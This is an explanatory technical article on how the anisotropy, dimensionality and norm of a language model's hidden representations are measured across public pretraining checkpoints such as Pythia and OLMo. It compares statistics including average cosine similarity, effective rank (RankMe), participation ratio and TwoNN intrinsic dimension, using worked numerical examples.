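# Tracking the anisotropy, dimensionality and norm of a language model's hidden representations during pretraining

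## What is being measured, and why over the course of training

At each layer, a language model computes a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, for every token (a word or a piece of a word). These vectors are its hidden representations. The vectors that one layer produces for a large enough sample of text form a cloud of points in a high-dimensional space, and the cloud's shape changes as the model trains. Anisotropy is how unevenly the vectors spread over the available directions, dimensionality is how many directions they use, and norm is how long they are. Some developers publish copies of their models from many stages of training, so anyone can feed the same text to each copy and measure how the three properties change from random initialisation to the finished model.

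### From tokens to vectors

The models here are autoregressive transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the computation as a series of additions to a running sum. The model first converts each token into a starting vector, its embedding. A stack of blocks follows, each with an attention layer, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Every layer reads from the running sum through a linear projection and adds its own output back. With e for the embedding and aᵢ and mᵢ for what the attention layer and the MLP of block i add, the vector after block k is

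h = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₖ + mₖ).

The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token after one block is the hidden representation that the statistics describe. After the last block, the model multiplies this vector by an unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry. The dot product of the vector with a token's row is that token's score as the next token.

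The residual stream has the same width in every block, with 512 dimensions in the smallest model of the Pythia suite, introduced below, and 5,120 in the largest. Elhage and colleagues compare these dimensions to bandwidth. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. This scarcity of dimensions is one reason to count how many a model uses.

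Most designs normalise the stream before each layer uses it. Pythia uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. Before the learned scale and shift, the result always has a length equal to the square root of the number of coordinates, about 45 for a width of 2,048, whatever the length of the original vector. The layer therefore responds to the vector's direction but not its length.

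Length still matters indirectly, because an addition of fixed size changes the stream's direction less as the stream's vector grows longer. If a layer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the stream's vector, it turns a stream vector of length 20 by about 27 degrees and one of length 100 by about 6. There is also a normalisation between the final block and the unembedding, so norms measured before and after it are different quantities.

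### Steps, schedules and checkpoints

Pretraining is the long first stage of a model's training, in which an optimiser adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token in a very large body of text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss curve plots the loss against training time. Each update of the weights is one step. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained each model for 143,000 steps. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, for a total of about 300 billion.

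The learning rate and weight decay both affect the geometry of the hidden representations. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. A run usually starts with a warm-up, in which the rate climbs from near zero to its peak. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the Pythia recipe in *Learning to Read Out*, using a warm-up of 1,430 steps, one per cent of a full Pythia run. In Pythia the rate then declines along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Because both settings affect the size of the weights, and the weights determine the hidden vectors, a bend in the curve of a geometric measure over training can come from the schedule as well as from anything the model has learned.

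A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one training step. To compare checkpoints, a researcher runs the same collection of texts, the probe set, through each one, which gives one cloud of vectors per layer per checkpoint.

### The shape of a cloud

The statistics can be illustrated in two dimensions, with each hidden representation drawn as a dot on a sheet of paper with the origin marked. An arrow from the origin to a dot has a length and a direction. The dots together have a centre, which may lie far from the origin, and a spread around that centre.

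The covariance matrix describes how a cloud of points is spread. In two dimensions, its four entries are the variances of the horizontal and vertical coordinates and their covariance, which appears twice and is large and positive when points far to the right also tend to be high up. Suppose both variances are 5 and the covariance is 4. The cloud is then stretched along the rising diagonal, even though the two coordinates have equal variance. The eigenvectors of the matrix are the directions of the cloud's long and short axes, and the eigenvalues, here 9 and 1, are the variances along them. The long axis accounts for nine tenths of the variance, and the cloud is three times as long as it is wide because the standard deviations are 3 and 1. If the covariance were zero, both eigenvalues would be 5 and the cloud would be round.

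The method is the same in principle with 5,120 coordinates. The researcher subtracts the mean vector, stacks the M centred vectors as the rows of a matrix F, and computes C = FᵀF / M, which has one eigenvalue for each coordinate. Sorted from largest to smallest, the eigenvalues form the spectrum. A steep drop means the vectors vary mostly along a few directions, while a slow decline means the variation is spread across many. Rotating the whole cloud of vectors does not change the eigenvalues. This suits the residual stream because, in the idealised account of Elhage and colleagues, which sets normalisation aside, rotating the stream and every matrix that touches it would not change the model's behaviour.

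Moving the centre of the cigar-shaped cloud to (30, 30) leaves its covariance matrix unchanged. But the vectors from the origin to its points now all point in nearly the same direction, so the cosine of the angle between any two of them is close to 1. Writers use "anisotropy" both for a large share of variance on the top direction and for a high average cosine similarity, and representations can have one without the other.

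### The public checkpoint suites

Few organisations publish the intermediate states of their models, so most of the research uses two families of models. One is Pythia, from the open research group EleutherAI, which has eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a collection of English-language text, and once on a deduplicated copy of it. Models trained on the same version saw the data in the same order. Each of the 16 models has 154 public checkpoints: one at initialisation, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Twelve of the 154 fall within the first 1,430 steps, or 1% of training.

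Each Pythia curve comes from a single training run, because Biderman and colleagues estimated that running 25 random seeds would cost about 10 million dollars. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) also reports that the public 1B checkpoint at step 116,000 is faulty, so a spike at that step would be an artefact.

The other family is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *OLMo* (2024) announced more than 500 checkpoints at 1,000-step intervals for its 1B and 7B models, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) introduced successors of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters with up to 6 trillion training tokens. These runs are far longer than Pythia's and closer to current practice, but their earliest public checkpoints come later in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, lists the earliest checkpoints of three 1B-class models,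 including OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts relative of OLMo that uses only part of its weights for each token. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) gives the earliest checkpoint for OLMo 2 7B.

*Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 public checkpoints for OLMo 2 1B, but the first after initialisation is at step 10,000. Ai2 later reran the first 37,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The model card for the rerun, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, warns that it is not identical to the original run because training at this scale is not deterministic.

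| Model | Length of run (tokens) | First public checkpoint after initialisation | Share of run already past | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 300 billion | 2 million | 0.0007% | Biderman and colleagues |
| OLMo 1B (July 2024) | 3 trillion | 2 billion | 0.07% | Xu |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5.1 trillion | 20 billion | 0.4% | Xu |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 trillion | 1 billion | 0.03% | *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* |
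| OLMo 2 1B, original run | about 4 trillion | 21 billion | 0.5% | Ai2 |
| OLMo 2 1B, repeated opening | first 37,000 steps only | 2.1 billion | 0.05% | Ai2 |

Checkpoint spacing varies just as widely in newer suites. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), OLMo 3 7B has a checkpoint roughly every 4 billion tokens, while the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model has one roughly every 210 billion.

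### Circuits and capability transitions

A circuit is a group of components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 2020 work by Chris Olah and collaborators, who treated neural networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. The best-known example in language models is the induction head. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and an induction head is one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which copies information about the preceding token into each position. The induction head can then attend to positions whose preceding token matches the current one and raise the score of the token it finds there.

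Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested for induction heads by showing models repeated sequences of random tokens. In models with more than one layer, the heads appeared abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier context. The gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text went from under 0.15 nats (units of natural logarithm) to about 0.4 and stayed there. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no comparable jump. For their large models, however, Olsson and colleagues had only 15 points in time, and they acknowledge that seeing the changes happen together is weaker evidence at that resolution.

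Pythia's checkpoints are no more closely spaced here. Those at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 correspond to 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 billion tokens, so only one falls inside the window that Olsson and colleagues found in their own models. Pythia's 1,430-step warm-up also ends in this period, at 3 billion tokens, and He and colleagues found that the model's unembedding matrix reorganises between about step 512 and step 1,600. If a geometric statistic changes direction between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the checkpoints alone cannot show which of these events it is associated with.

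A capability transition is the stretch of training in which a model goes from failing a defined task to performing it. Its timing depends on how the task is scored. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) counts a capability as acquired if the model's most likely next token is the correct answer at the end of training, then searches backwards for the first step at which this was true. With ten random seeds for each model size, the same capability appeared at different steps in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. In some runs of the smaller models, it never appeared.

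A rule of this kind also measures when something appears in the model's output, which can be later than when it appears in the hidden representations. For example, He et al. give Pythia 1B the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". At step 1,000, the model ranks the wrong continuation, "is", above "are". Multiplying the same hidden representation by the unembedding matrix from the end of training ranks "are" above "is".

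### What the loss curve leaves out

Developers watch the loss, which mostly falls smoothly. One exception is a small bump while induction heads form, but Olsson and colleagues point out how unusual that is. Because the curve averages over many thousands of tokens, the arrival of a skill such as arithmetic would barely show on it. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracks the effective rank of hidden representations, roughly the number of directions in use, in Pythia and OLMo 2 models. Effective rank fell, rose and fell again while the loss fell almost without interruption.

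If turning points in these statistics line up with new circuits or capabilities, they would show something about learning that the loss does not. Olsson and colleagues worry that undesired or dangerous behaviour could emerge as abruptly as induction heads do. A statistic that changed beforehand would warn developers during training, without a separate test for every skill that worried them.

The early evidence on such precursors is mixed. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracked effective rank on prompts from particular tasks in three Pythia models. On a hard logical deduction task, effective rank in the 2.8B model collapsed and recovered about 49,000 steps, or a third of the run, before the model could do the task. On seven easier benchmarks, effective rank gave no advance signal, although it also collapsed in the same early stretch of training. A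 collapse that happens early in training on every task does little to help a developer predict which capability will emerge, or when.

Peaks are harder to use during a live run than in a retrospective study, because a peak can be recognised only after the curve has fallen some way. With checkpoints thousands of steps apart, the change it was supposed to predict may already have happened by then.

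## Choosing a statistic: anisotropy, effective rank and intrinsic dimension

Whether a curve has a turning point, and where, depends on the statistic the researcher plots. On the same checkpoints, one measure of dimensionality can rise while another falls, even when two papers use the same name for both. This literature mostly uses six statistics. Average cosine similarity compares the directions of pairs of vectors. The top-direction variance share, the participation ratio, the effective rank and the spectral decay exponent each summarize the covariance spectrum in one number. TwoNN uses the distances between neighbouring points. Doubling the length of every vector leaves all six unchanged, so growth in the norm needs a separate measurement.

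### Average cosine similarity

Take n hidden representations from unrelated places in the probe set and average the cosine of the angle between them over all pairs:

average cosine = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j.

An average cosine near 0 means that the vectors share no common direction, and one near 1 means that they all point roughly the same way. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, used this average as a baseline when measuring how much a word's vector depends on the sentence around it. The raw measure was the cosine between vectors of the same word in different sentences. If unrelated words have an average cosine of 0.99, then even a same-word cosine of 0.95 means that context pushes the word's vectors further apart than those of unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average over random words, estimated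 from 1,000 of them, from the same-word cosine. For BERT and GPT-2, two early transformer models, the baseline was close to 1 in some cases, which led people to describe hidden representations as a "narrow cone".

Later work objected to using the average cosine to describe the cloud's shape because it depends heavily on the mean, as with the cigar-shaped cloud moved to (30, 30). *IsoScore* (2021) shows that subtracting the mean vector brings the average cosine to about 0 however stretched the cloud is. If the vectors have similar lengths, the average cosine is close to ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + V), where m is the mean vector and V is the total variance, the sum of all the eigenvalues. With a mean of length 20 and a total variance of 20, this gives 400/420, or about 0.95, whether the variance lies along five directions or five thousand. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) describes the average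 cosine as the most common measure of isotropy, but also objects that it does not measure isotropy.

A few coordinates can also account for most of the average cosine. The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖), so a researcher can average each term separately over random pairs. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) did this for transformer language models and found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the total. For example, suppose 999 coordinates are independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and the remaining one equals 30 in every vector. The average cosine is then about 900/1,899, or 0.47, and without that one coordinate it would be 0.

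For training curves this means that a rising average cosine shows the cloud's centre moving away from the origin relative to its spread.

### Four summaries of the covariance spectrum

The spectral measures all use the covariance eigenvalues of the centred cloud, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives its share of the variance, pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ. The running example for the formulas is a five-dimensional cloud with eigenvalues 16, 1, 1, 1 and 1. They sum to 20, so the first share is 0.8 and the other four are 0.05 each. The standard deviation is 4 along the first axis and 1 along each of the others, so the cloud is elongated in one direction.

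**Top-direction variance share.** This is p₁ = λ₁ / Σλ, which is 0.8 here. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) uses it as its anisotropy score. It responds strongly to anything that creates one dominant direction, and the later eigenvalues affect it only through their sum. The eigenvalues 16, 4, 0, 0 and 0 also give 0.8, although that cloud occupies two directions and the first cloud occupies five.

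**Participation ratio.** The formula is

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

which gives 400/260, or 1.54, in the example. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly k, and for that reason people read it as a count of directions. Squaring gives most of the weight to the large eigenvalues. The four short axes together hold a fifth of the variance, yet they raise the count by only about half a direction above 1.

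**Effective rank.** Here the researcher treats the shares as probabilities and takes the exponential of their entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The entropy in the example is 0.78 nats, and its exponential, the effective rank, is 2.18. The effective rank also equals k for k equal eigenvalues. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which uses both the effective rank and the participation ratio to study how similar language models' outputs are, notes that the two often agree qualitatively but can differ when the spectrum has a heavy tail, because entropy is more sensitive to the tail. For any given set of eigenvalues, the inverse of the top share is at most the participation ratio, which is at most the effective rank, which is at most the number of non-zero eigenvalues. In the example, these are 1.25, 1.54, 2.18 and 5.

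**Spectral decay exponent.** This measure assumes that the eigenvalues follow a power law, λᵢ ∝ i^(−α), and estimates α as the steepness of a straight line fitted to the spectrum on logarithmic axes. An exponent of 0 means a flat spectrum, and a larger one means that variance concentrates on the leading directions. Li and colleagues track it beside the effective rank and note that it has the advantage of not changing with the width of the model. A spectrum with α = 1 has an effective rank of about 180 over 1,000 directions and about 487 over 5,000, while its participation ratio rises from about 34 to 50. Pythia's largest model is ten times as wide as its smallest, so differences in effective rank across its sizes reflect both the shape of the spectrum and the width of the model, while α isolates the shape.

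Fitting α assumes that the spectrum follows a power law. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) found power-law spectra in the intermediate layers of three kinds of image network, along with a strong correlation between how close α is to 1 and performance on later tasks. Li and colleagues report heavy-tailed, power-law spectra for language models as well. When a spectrum does not follow a power law, the fitted exponent can depend heavily on which eigenvalues are included. For the eigenvalues 16, 1, 1, 1 and 1, a line through all five points gives α = 1.64, but leaving out the first point gives 0. A spectrum with one huge eigenvalue and a long flat remainder would behave the same way, so a paper that reports α should also state which eigenvalues it used in the fit.

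### One name, several quantities

Published definitions also differ in whether they take the spectrum from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix or from the singular values of F, the matrix of centred vectors. Each singular value is the square root of the matching eigenvalue, up to a constant that cancels when the values are divided by their sum. The top-direction share is the same either way if the singular values are squared, as Razzhigaev and colleagues do. For the effective rank, some papers square the singular values and others do not.

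In the example, the unsquared singular values are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, up to that constant. The first has a share of 0.5 and the others 0.125 each, so the exponential of the entropy is 4.00, compared with 2.18 for the eigenvalues. Taking square roots flattens a spectrum, so the effective rank computed from singular values is always at least as large as the one computed from eigenvalues.

Both versions are called RankMe. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the name, defines it on singular values, while Li and colleagues define it on covariance eigenvalues. *Anatomy of Capability Emergence* (Billa, 2026), a preprint that studies Pythia and small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, also uses singular values. For the same cloud, Li and colleagues would therefore report a RankMe of 2.18 and Billa would report 4.00.

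The term "participation ratio" is also ambiguous. Xu uses it for the exponential of the entropy of the squared singular values, which is the effective rank. In the example, the effective rank is 2.18 and the usual participation ratio is 1.54. Xu also computes it on the output of a single attention head, while the other studies use the whole hidden representation. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) instead applies the participation-ratio formula to singular values and gives it a new name. Hadfield notes that other fields call the same formula the "concentration ratio", "effective dimension" or "effective sample size".

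The table gives the four quantities for the example. The last column gives their values when the cloud's centre is 20 units from the origin along one of the short axes and the researcher does not subtract the mean.

| Formula | Applied to | Name and source | Value, centred | Value, not centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential of entropy | eigenvalues | RankMe (Li and colleagues); participation ratio (Xu) | 2.18 | 1.24 |
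| Exponential of entropy | singular values | RankMe (Garrido and colleagues; Billa) | 4.00 | 2.39 |
| Squared sum over sum of squares | eigenvalues | participation ratio (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*) | 1.54 | 1.10 |
| Squared sum over sum of squares | singular values | Patnaik-Pearson dimension (Hadfield) | 3.20 | 1.74 |

Centring matters because an uncentred effective rank falls whenever the cloud of representations drifts away from the origin, so it partly duplicates the average cosine. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* computes both of its measures on centred data, since otherwise the mean direction dominates the spectrum. Li and colleagues also assume centred features. Garrido and colleagues write their formula for the embedding matrix without centring it, and Billa's description mentions no centring step.

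The eigenvalue and singular-value versions can differ in the direction of change as well as in level, which matters for a study of turning points. Suppose that the eigenvalues are 16, 1, 1, 1, 1 at one checkpoint, and that at the next three are equal and two are zero. The effective rank rises from 2.18 to 3 when computed on eigenvalues, but falls from 4.00 to 3 when computed on singular values. One researcher would record an expansion and another a compression, and both would have computed their number correctly. The variance has become more even among the leading directions, while the faint ones have disappeared. Spectra this extreme may be rare in practice, but the example shows that the timing of phases cannot be compared between papers that use different definitions. No formula converts one version to the other, because the effective rank alone does not determine the spectrum. The comparison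 requires the full list of eigenvalues or a fresh computation from the public checkpoints.

### Where RankMe came from, and what critics dispute

RankMe was first developed for image models. In joint-embedding self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabelled pictures by giving similar vectors to compatible inputs, typically two altered views of one picture. A network can do this too easily by giving every picture nearly the same vector, or by confining the vectors to a few directions, which is called dimensional collapse. Either problem is hard to detect from the loss. Developers therefore chose settings such as the learning rate by training a classifier on labelled images, which partly defeats the purpose of learning without labels.

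Garrido and colleagues proposed effective rank, which they called RankMe, as a substitute for the labels. They took the entropy formula from work by Roy and Vetterli in 2007 and justified it with Cover's theorem, which implies that a linear classifier fits its training data better when its input has a higher rank. Their tests covered 110 models from five training methods and 11 datasets. Choosing the settings with the highest RankMe achieved most of the accuracy that developers get by choosing with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A high rank was necessary for good performance but did not guarantee it. On a dataset of car photographs, for example, the best model of one method did not have the highest rank. They advised using RankMe only to compare runs of the same method, because rank is one of several influences on performance.

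This evidence does not bear directly on a language model's training curve. Garrido and colleagues compared the ends of separate training runs, not successive points within one run. They also measured the output of a projector, an extra network that developers place on top of the encoder during training and then discard. Language models have no projector, and their loss already tracks progress well, so they don't share the difficulty that motivated the original work.

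In *LiDAR*, Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) also object to the principle. They argue that a simple linear map can give the covariance spectrum any shape, so a full-rank spectrum need not reflect anything useful. In the example, shrinking the long axis by a factor of four turns the eigenvalues into 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and raises every count of directions to 5, but it neither adds nor removes information, and a linear classifier could undo the change. Thilak and colleagues add that even a random mapping could have a high effective rank.

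Their main empirical case is I-JEPA, a method in which an image model predicts the representations of masked regions. The rank rose quickly early in training and then dropped, and the best performance came far from the peak. This is a reason for caution in treating a rise and fall of effective rank in a language model as a sign of improving or declining quality.

Thilak and colleagues propose replacing RankMe with a measure that compares how much the vectors vary between different images with how much they vary between altered copies of one image, and applies the entropy formula to that comparison. They tested both measures against accuracy using Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings that equals 1 for a perfect match. When they varied one setting at a time, τ was 0.58 for RankMe and up to 0.82 for the new measure. When they drew all settings at random, the two nearly matched,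 at 0.83 for RankMe and at most 0.86 for the new measure, and RankMe computed on altered images reached 0.90. The criticism of RankMe in principle is therefore stronger than the evidence that the replacement does better. The replacement also needs altered copies of each input, which have no natural equivalent in next-token prediction.

Studies outside photography also raise doubts about effective rank. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) compared four encoders for brain scans and found that their order by effective rank did not match their order by accuracy in detecting disease. In speech, *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) points out that earlier work had correlated a speech version of RankMe with later performance without reporting how well the pretraining loss predicted that performance. For language models,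 too, the important question is whether effective rank adds anything to the loss, which is already computed during training.

Researchers also disagree about which of the two spectral measures to use. Garrido and colleagues argue that the decay exponent rests on assumptions that fail once the representations have collapsed, and they found that RankMe selected better models on average. The effective rank requires no assumption about the form of the spectrum, which favours it for the collapse phase early in pretraining, when a power-law fit is least trustworthy.

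### Intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

Spectral measures count the linear directions in which the cloud of representations extends. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the cloud, even if the cloud curves. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube extends in three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is two because two coordinates locate any point on it.

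TwoNN, from Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, estimates this number from two distances per point. For a given point, let r₁ be the distance to its nearest neighbour and r₂ the distance to the next nearest, and let μ = r₂/r₁. Assume that, within the distance r₂, the points fill a space of dimension d with constant density. Once the position of the farther neighbour is fixed, the nearer one is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The volume of a ball of radius r grows as r^d. The chance that the nearer neighbour lies within r₂/x of the centre is therefore (1/x)^d, and so

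P(μ > x) = x^(−d) for x ≥ 1.

The density cancels out of this formula. Facco and colleagues derive the same formula by a longer route, using the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours. They emphasise that the method works even when the cloud is dense in one region and thin in another, provided that the density hardly changes over the distance from a point to its second neighbour.

Taking logarithms gives P(ln μ > t) = e^(−dt), an exponential distribution with mean 1/d, so the estimate of d is the inverse of the average of ln μ over all points. An average of 0.05 gives an intrinsic dimension of 20, and 0.04 gives 25. These averages are small because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. The second neighbour is typically 41 per cent farther away than the first in two dimensions but only 3.5 per cent farther in 20, so in high dimensions the estimate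 depends on differences of a few per cent.

Facco and colleagues sort the ratios and plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ, where F is the fraction of points with a ratio no larger than μ. They then fit a line through the origin and take its slope as the estimate of d. Razzhigaev and colleagues follow this procedure for language models, but their written steps omit the logarithm on the vertical axis, apparently by mistake, since the equation just before them includes it. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, treat the same distribution as a statistical model and estimate d by likelihood.

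Facco and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 points from clouds of known dimension. The estimate was 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube without edges and 2.01 for a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions. For a 20-dimensional cloud with very heavy tails, it was only 6.05, because a few points with huge ratios tilted the fitted line. Dropping the 10% of points with the largest ratios raised the estimate to 22.16, and they made this trimming standard. The estimate also depends on the number of points, which matters for every comparison of checkpoints.

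The sources disagree on the direction of the remaining error. Facco and colleagues, who tested up to dimension 20, report overestimates for Gaussian clouds and cubes with edges. Hadfield reports that TwoNN underestimates the dimension of synthetic data whose true dimension is known, and describes this as well known. Small differences in absolute intrinsic dimension therefore deserve little weight.

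TwoNN uses only the closest neighbours, so it measures the cloud at its finest scale, where noise can be mistaken for structure. Facco and colleagues showed this with a flat plane to which they added slight noise in 20 further directions. At moderate density the estimate was 2. With more points, the neighbours were so close together that the noise was as large as the distances between them, and the estimate rose. They recommend looking for a range of scales over which the estimate stays constant. Denti and colleagues address the problem more directly with Gride, an extension of TwoNN that uses the ratio of distances to more remote neighbours and is less sensitive to noise. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) applied Gride to Pythia 6.9B and found that the estimated dimension changed with the neighbour rank. It therefore used the rank at which the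 estimate changed least. Halving or doubling that rank made little difference to the profile of dimension across layers or to the layer where it peaked.

### Why linear and nearest-neighbour measures disagree

An extreme case shows how far apart the two kinds of measure can be. Consider a closed curve in 100 dimensions, with t running from 0 to 2π:

h(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t).

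Each coordinate has variance 1/2 and the coordinates are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix has 100 equal eigenvalues. The participation ratio and effective rank are both 100, whether computed from eigenvalues or singular values. The largest eigenvalue's share of the total variance is 0.01, and the decay exponent is 0. By every spectral measure the cloud fills its space evenly, but a single number, t, determines the position of each point. The curve is about 1,300 units long and bends no more sharply than a circle of radius 5. In a sample of 10,000 points, successive points along the curve are about 0.13 apart on average, and each point's nearest neighbours lie along the same almost straight stretch, so TwoNN returns a value close to 1.

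A Gaussian cloud with the same covariance matrix as the curve has identical spectral measures, but its true intrinsic dimension is 100 instead of 1. Adding faster oscillations to the curve, up to cos 100t and sin 100t, doubles the effective rank and leaves the intrinsic dimension at 1. Either quantity could therefore change without the other during pretraining. If effective rank rose while TwoNN stayed level, that would suggest a surface of fixed dimension bending into new directions. If both rose together, that would suggest the model had added new ways for its vectors to vary. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) computes both kinds of measure for each layer and treats them as different geometric properties.

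The linear count can exceed the intrinsic dimension, as it does for the winding curve, but the participation ratio and the effective rank can also fall below it because they discount weak directions. A count of every direction the cloud touches cannot be lower, because a surface cannot have more dimensions than the flat space that contains it. The cigar-shaped Gaussian cloud with eigenvalues 16, 1, 1, 1 and 1 has a participation ratio of 1.54, but its intrinsic dimension is 5 because it extends in all five directions near any point. Hadfield plots 1,000 points in a plane for which TwoNN returned 1.94 and the participation-ratio formula, applied to singular values, returned 1.51. He suggests that the spectral quantity describes the cloud globally and TwoNN describes it locally.

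Hadfield also derives a link between TwoNN and the participation ratio. The squared distance between two points of a Gaussian cloud is a weighted sum of squared normal variables. Approximating that sum by a simpler distribution with the same mean and variance suggests that TwoNN should return roughly a participation ratio. The weights are variances, so the argument leads to the participation ratio of the eigenvalues, although Hadfield's definition then uses singular values. The approximation may also be poor for nearest neighbours, because they come from the extreme low end of the distribution of distances, where matching the mean and variance guarantees little. With dense enough sampling, TwoNN moves away from the participation ratio and towards the full dimension of the cloud.

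The reversed order occurs in real models. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) found that on coherent text the participation ratio of the hidden representations was lower than the TwoNN estimate. The paper's explanation is that keeping only as many principal directions as the participation ratio indicates captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance, too little to describe the flat space around the cloud. The paper reports the participation ratio without interpreting it, and its main analysis uses a different linear measure, the number of principal directions needed to reach 99 per cent of the variance. For the example cloud, that number is 5. The threshold is arbitrary, and a high one makes the measure sensitive to directions with little variance.

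The local participation ratio is a compromise between the two kinds. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) describes it for recurrent networks. It is the participation ratio of only the nearest neighbours of a chosen point, and on the winding curve it is about 1. The paper nevertheless uses the global ratio and a 95 per cent variance threshold, because these agreed best with the dimension that theory predicted for its networks. Linear measures are adequate where the cloud is close to flat, and comparing them with TwoNN is one way to check whether it is.

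### An unrelated intrinsic dimension

In the literature on language models, "intrinsic dimension" also has a meaning that concerns weights rather than hidden representations. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) examines how many free parameters are needed to adapt a pretrained model to a new task. The method freezes the original weights θ₀ and sets θ = θ₀ + P(z), where P is a fixed random projection and z is a vector of d trainable numbers. The intrinsic dimension of the task is the smallest d that reaches 90 per cent of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, 207 numbers were enough to reach this threshold on the task of judging whether two sentences paraphrase each other.

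Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained the smaller RoBERTa from scratch for 200,000 steps, measured this intrinsic dimension on six tasks every 10,000 steps, and found that it fell throughout. This is compatible with reports that the intrinsic dimension of hidden representations first rises and then falls, because a model's vectors can spread over more dimensions while adapting the model takes fewer parameters.

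## Collecting activations so that checkpoints can be compared

A curve of effective rank over training shows how the model changed only if every checkpoint was measured in the same way. The researcher has to choose the probe texts, token positions, layers, centring, number of vectors, numerical precision and checkpoint spacing. A mistake in any of these choices can still produce a plausible number, so it helps to know the symptoms.

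### The probe set

The researcher selects and tokenizes the texts once and saves the token IDs, so that every checkpoint receives identical input. If each checkpoint received a fresh sample, differences in the measurements between neighbouring checkpoints would partly reflect differences between the texts.

One way to measure how much the choice of texts affects the results is to repeat the measurement on several samples. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, drew 50,000 distinct 20-token sequences from each of three corpora and divided them into groups of 10,000. They plotted the average over groups and corpora with a band of two standard deviations. A bend in a training curve that is smaller than such a band should not count as a turning point. The band does not include variation between training runs, which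 takes at least a second run to measure.

The texts can resemble the training data or come from elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues chose corpora similar to their models' training data. Li and colleagues used FineWeb, a collection of cleaned web pages, for both Pythia and OLMo 2, and found the same phases on other datasets. For small models trained on algorithmic tasks, Billa used prompts in the same format as the training examples, and for Pythia, sets of prompts written to test particular skills, such as word analogies.

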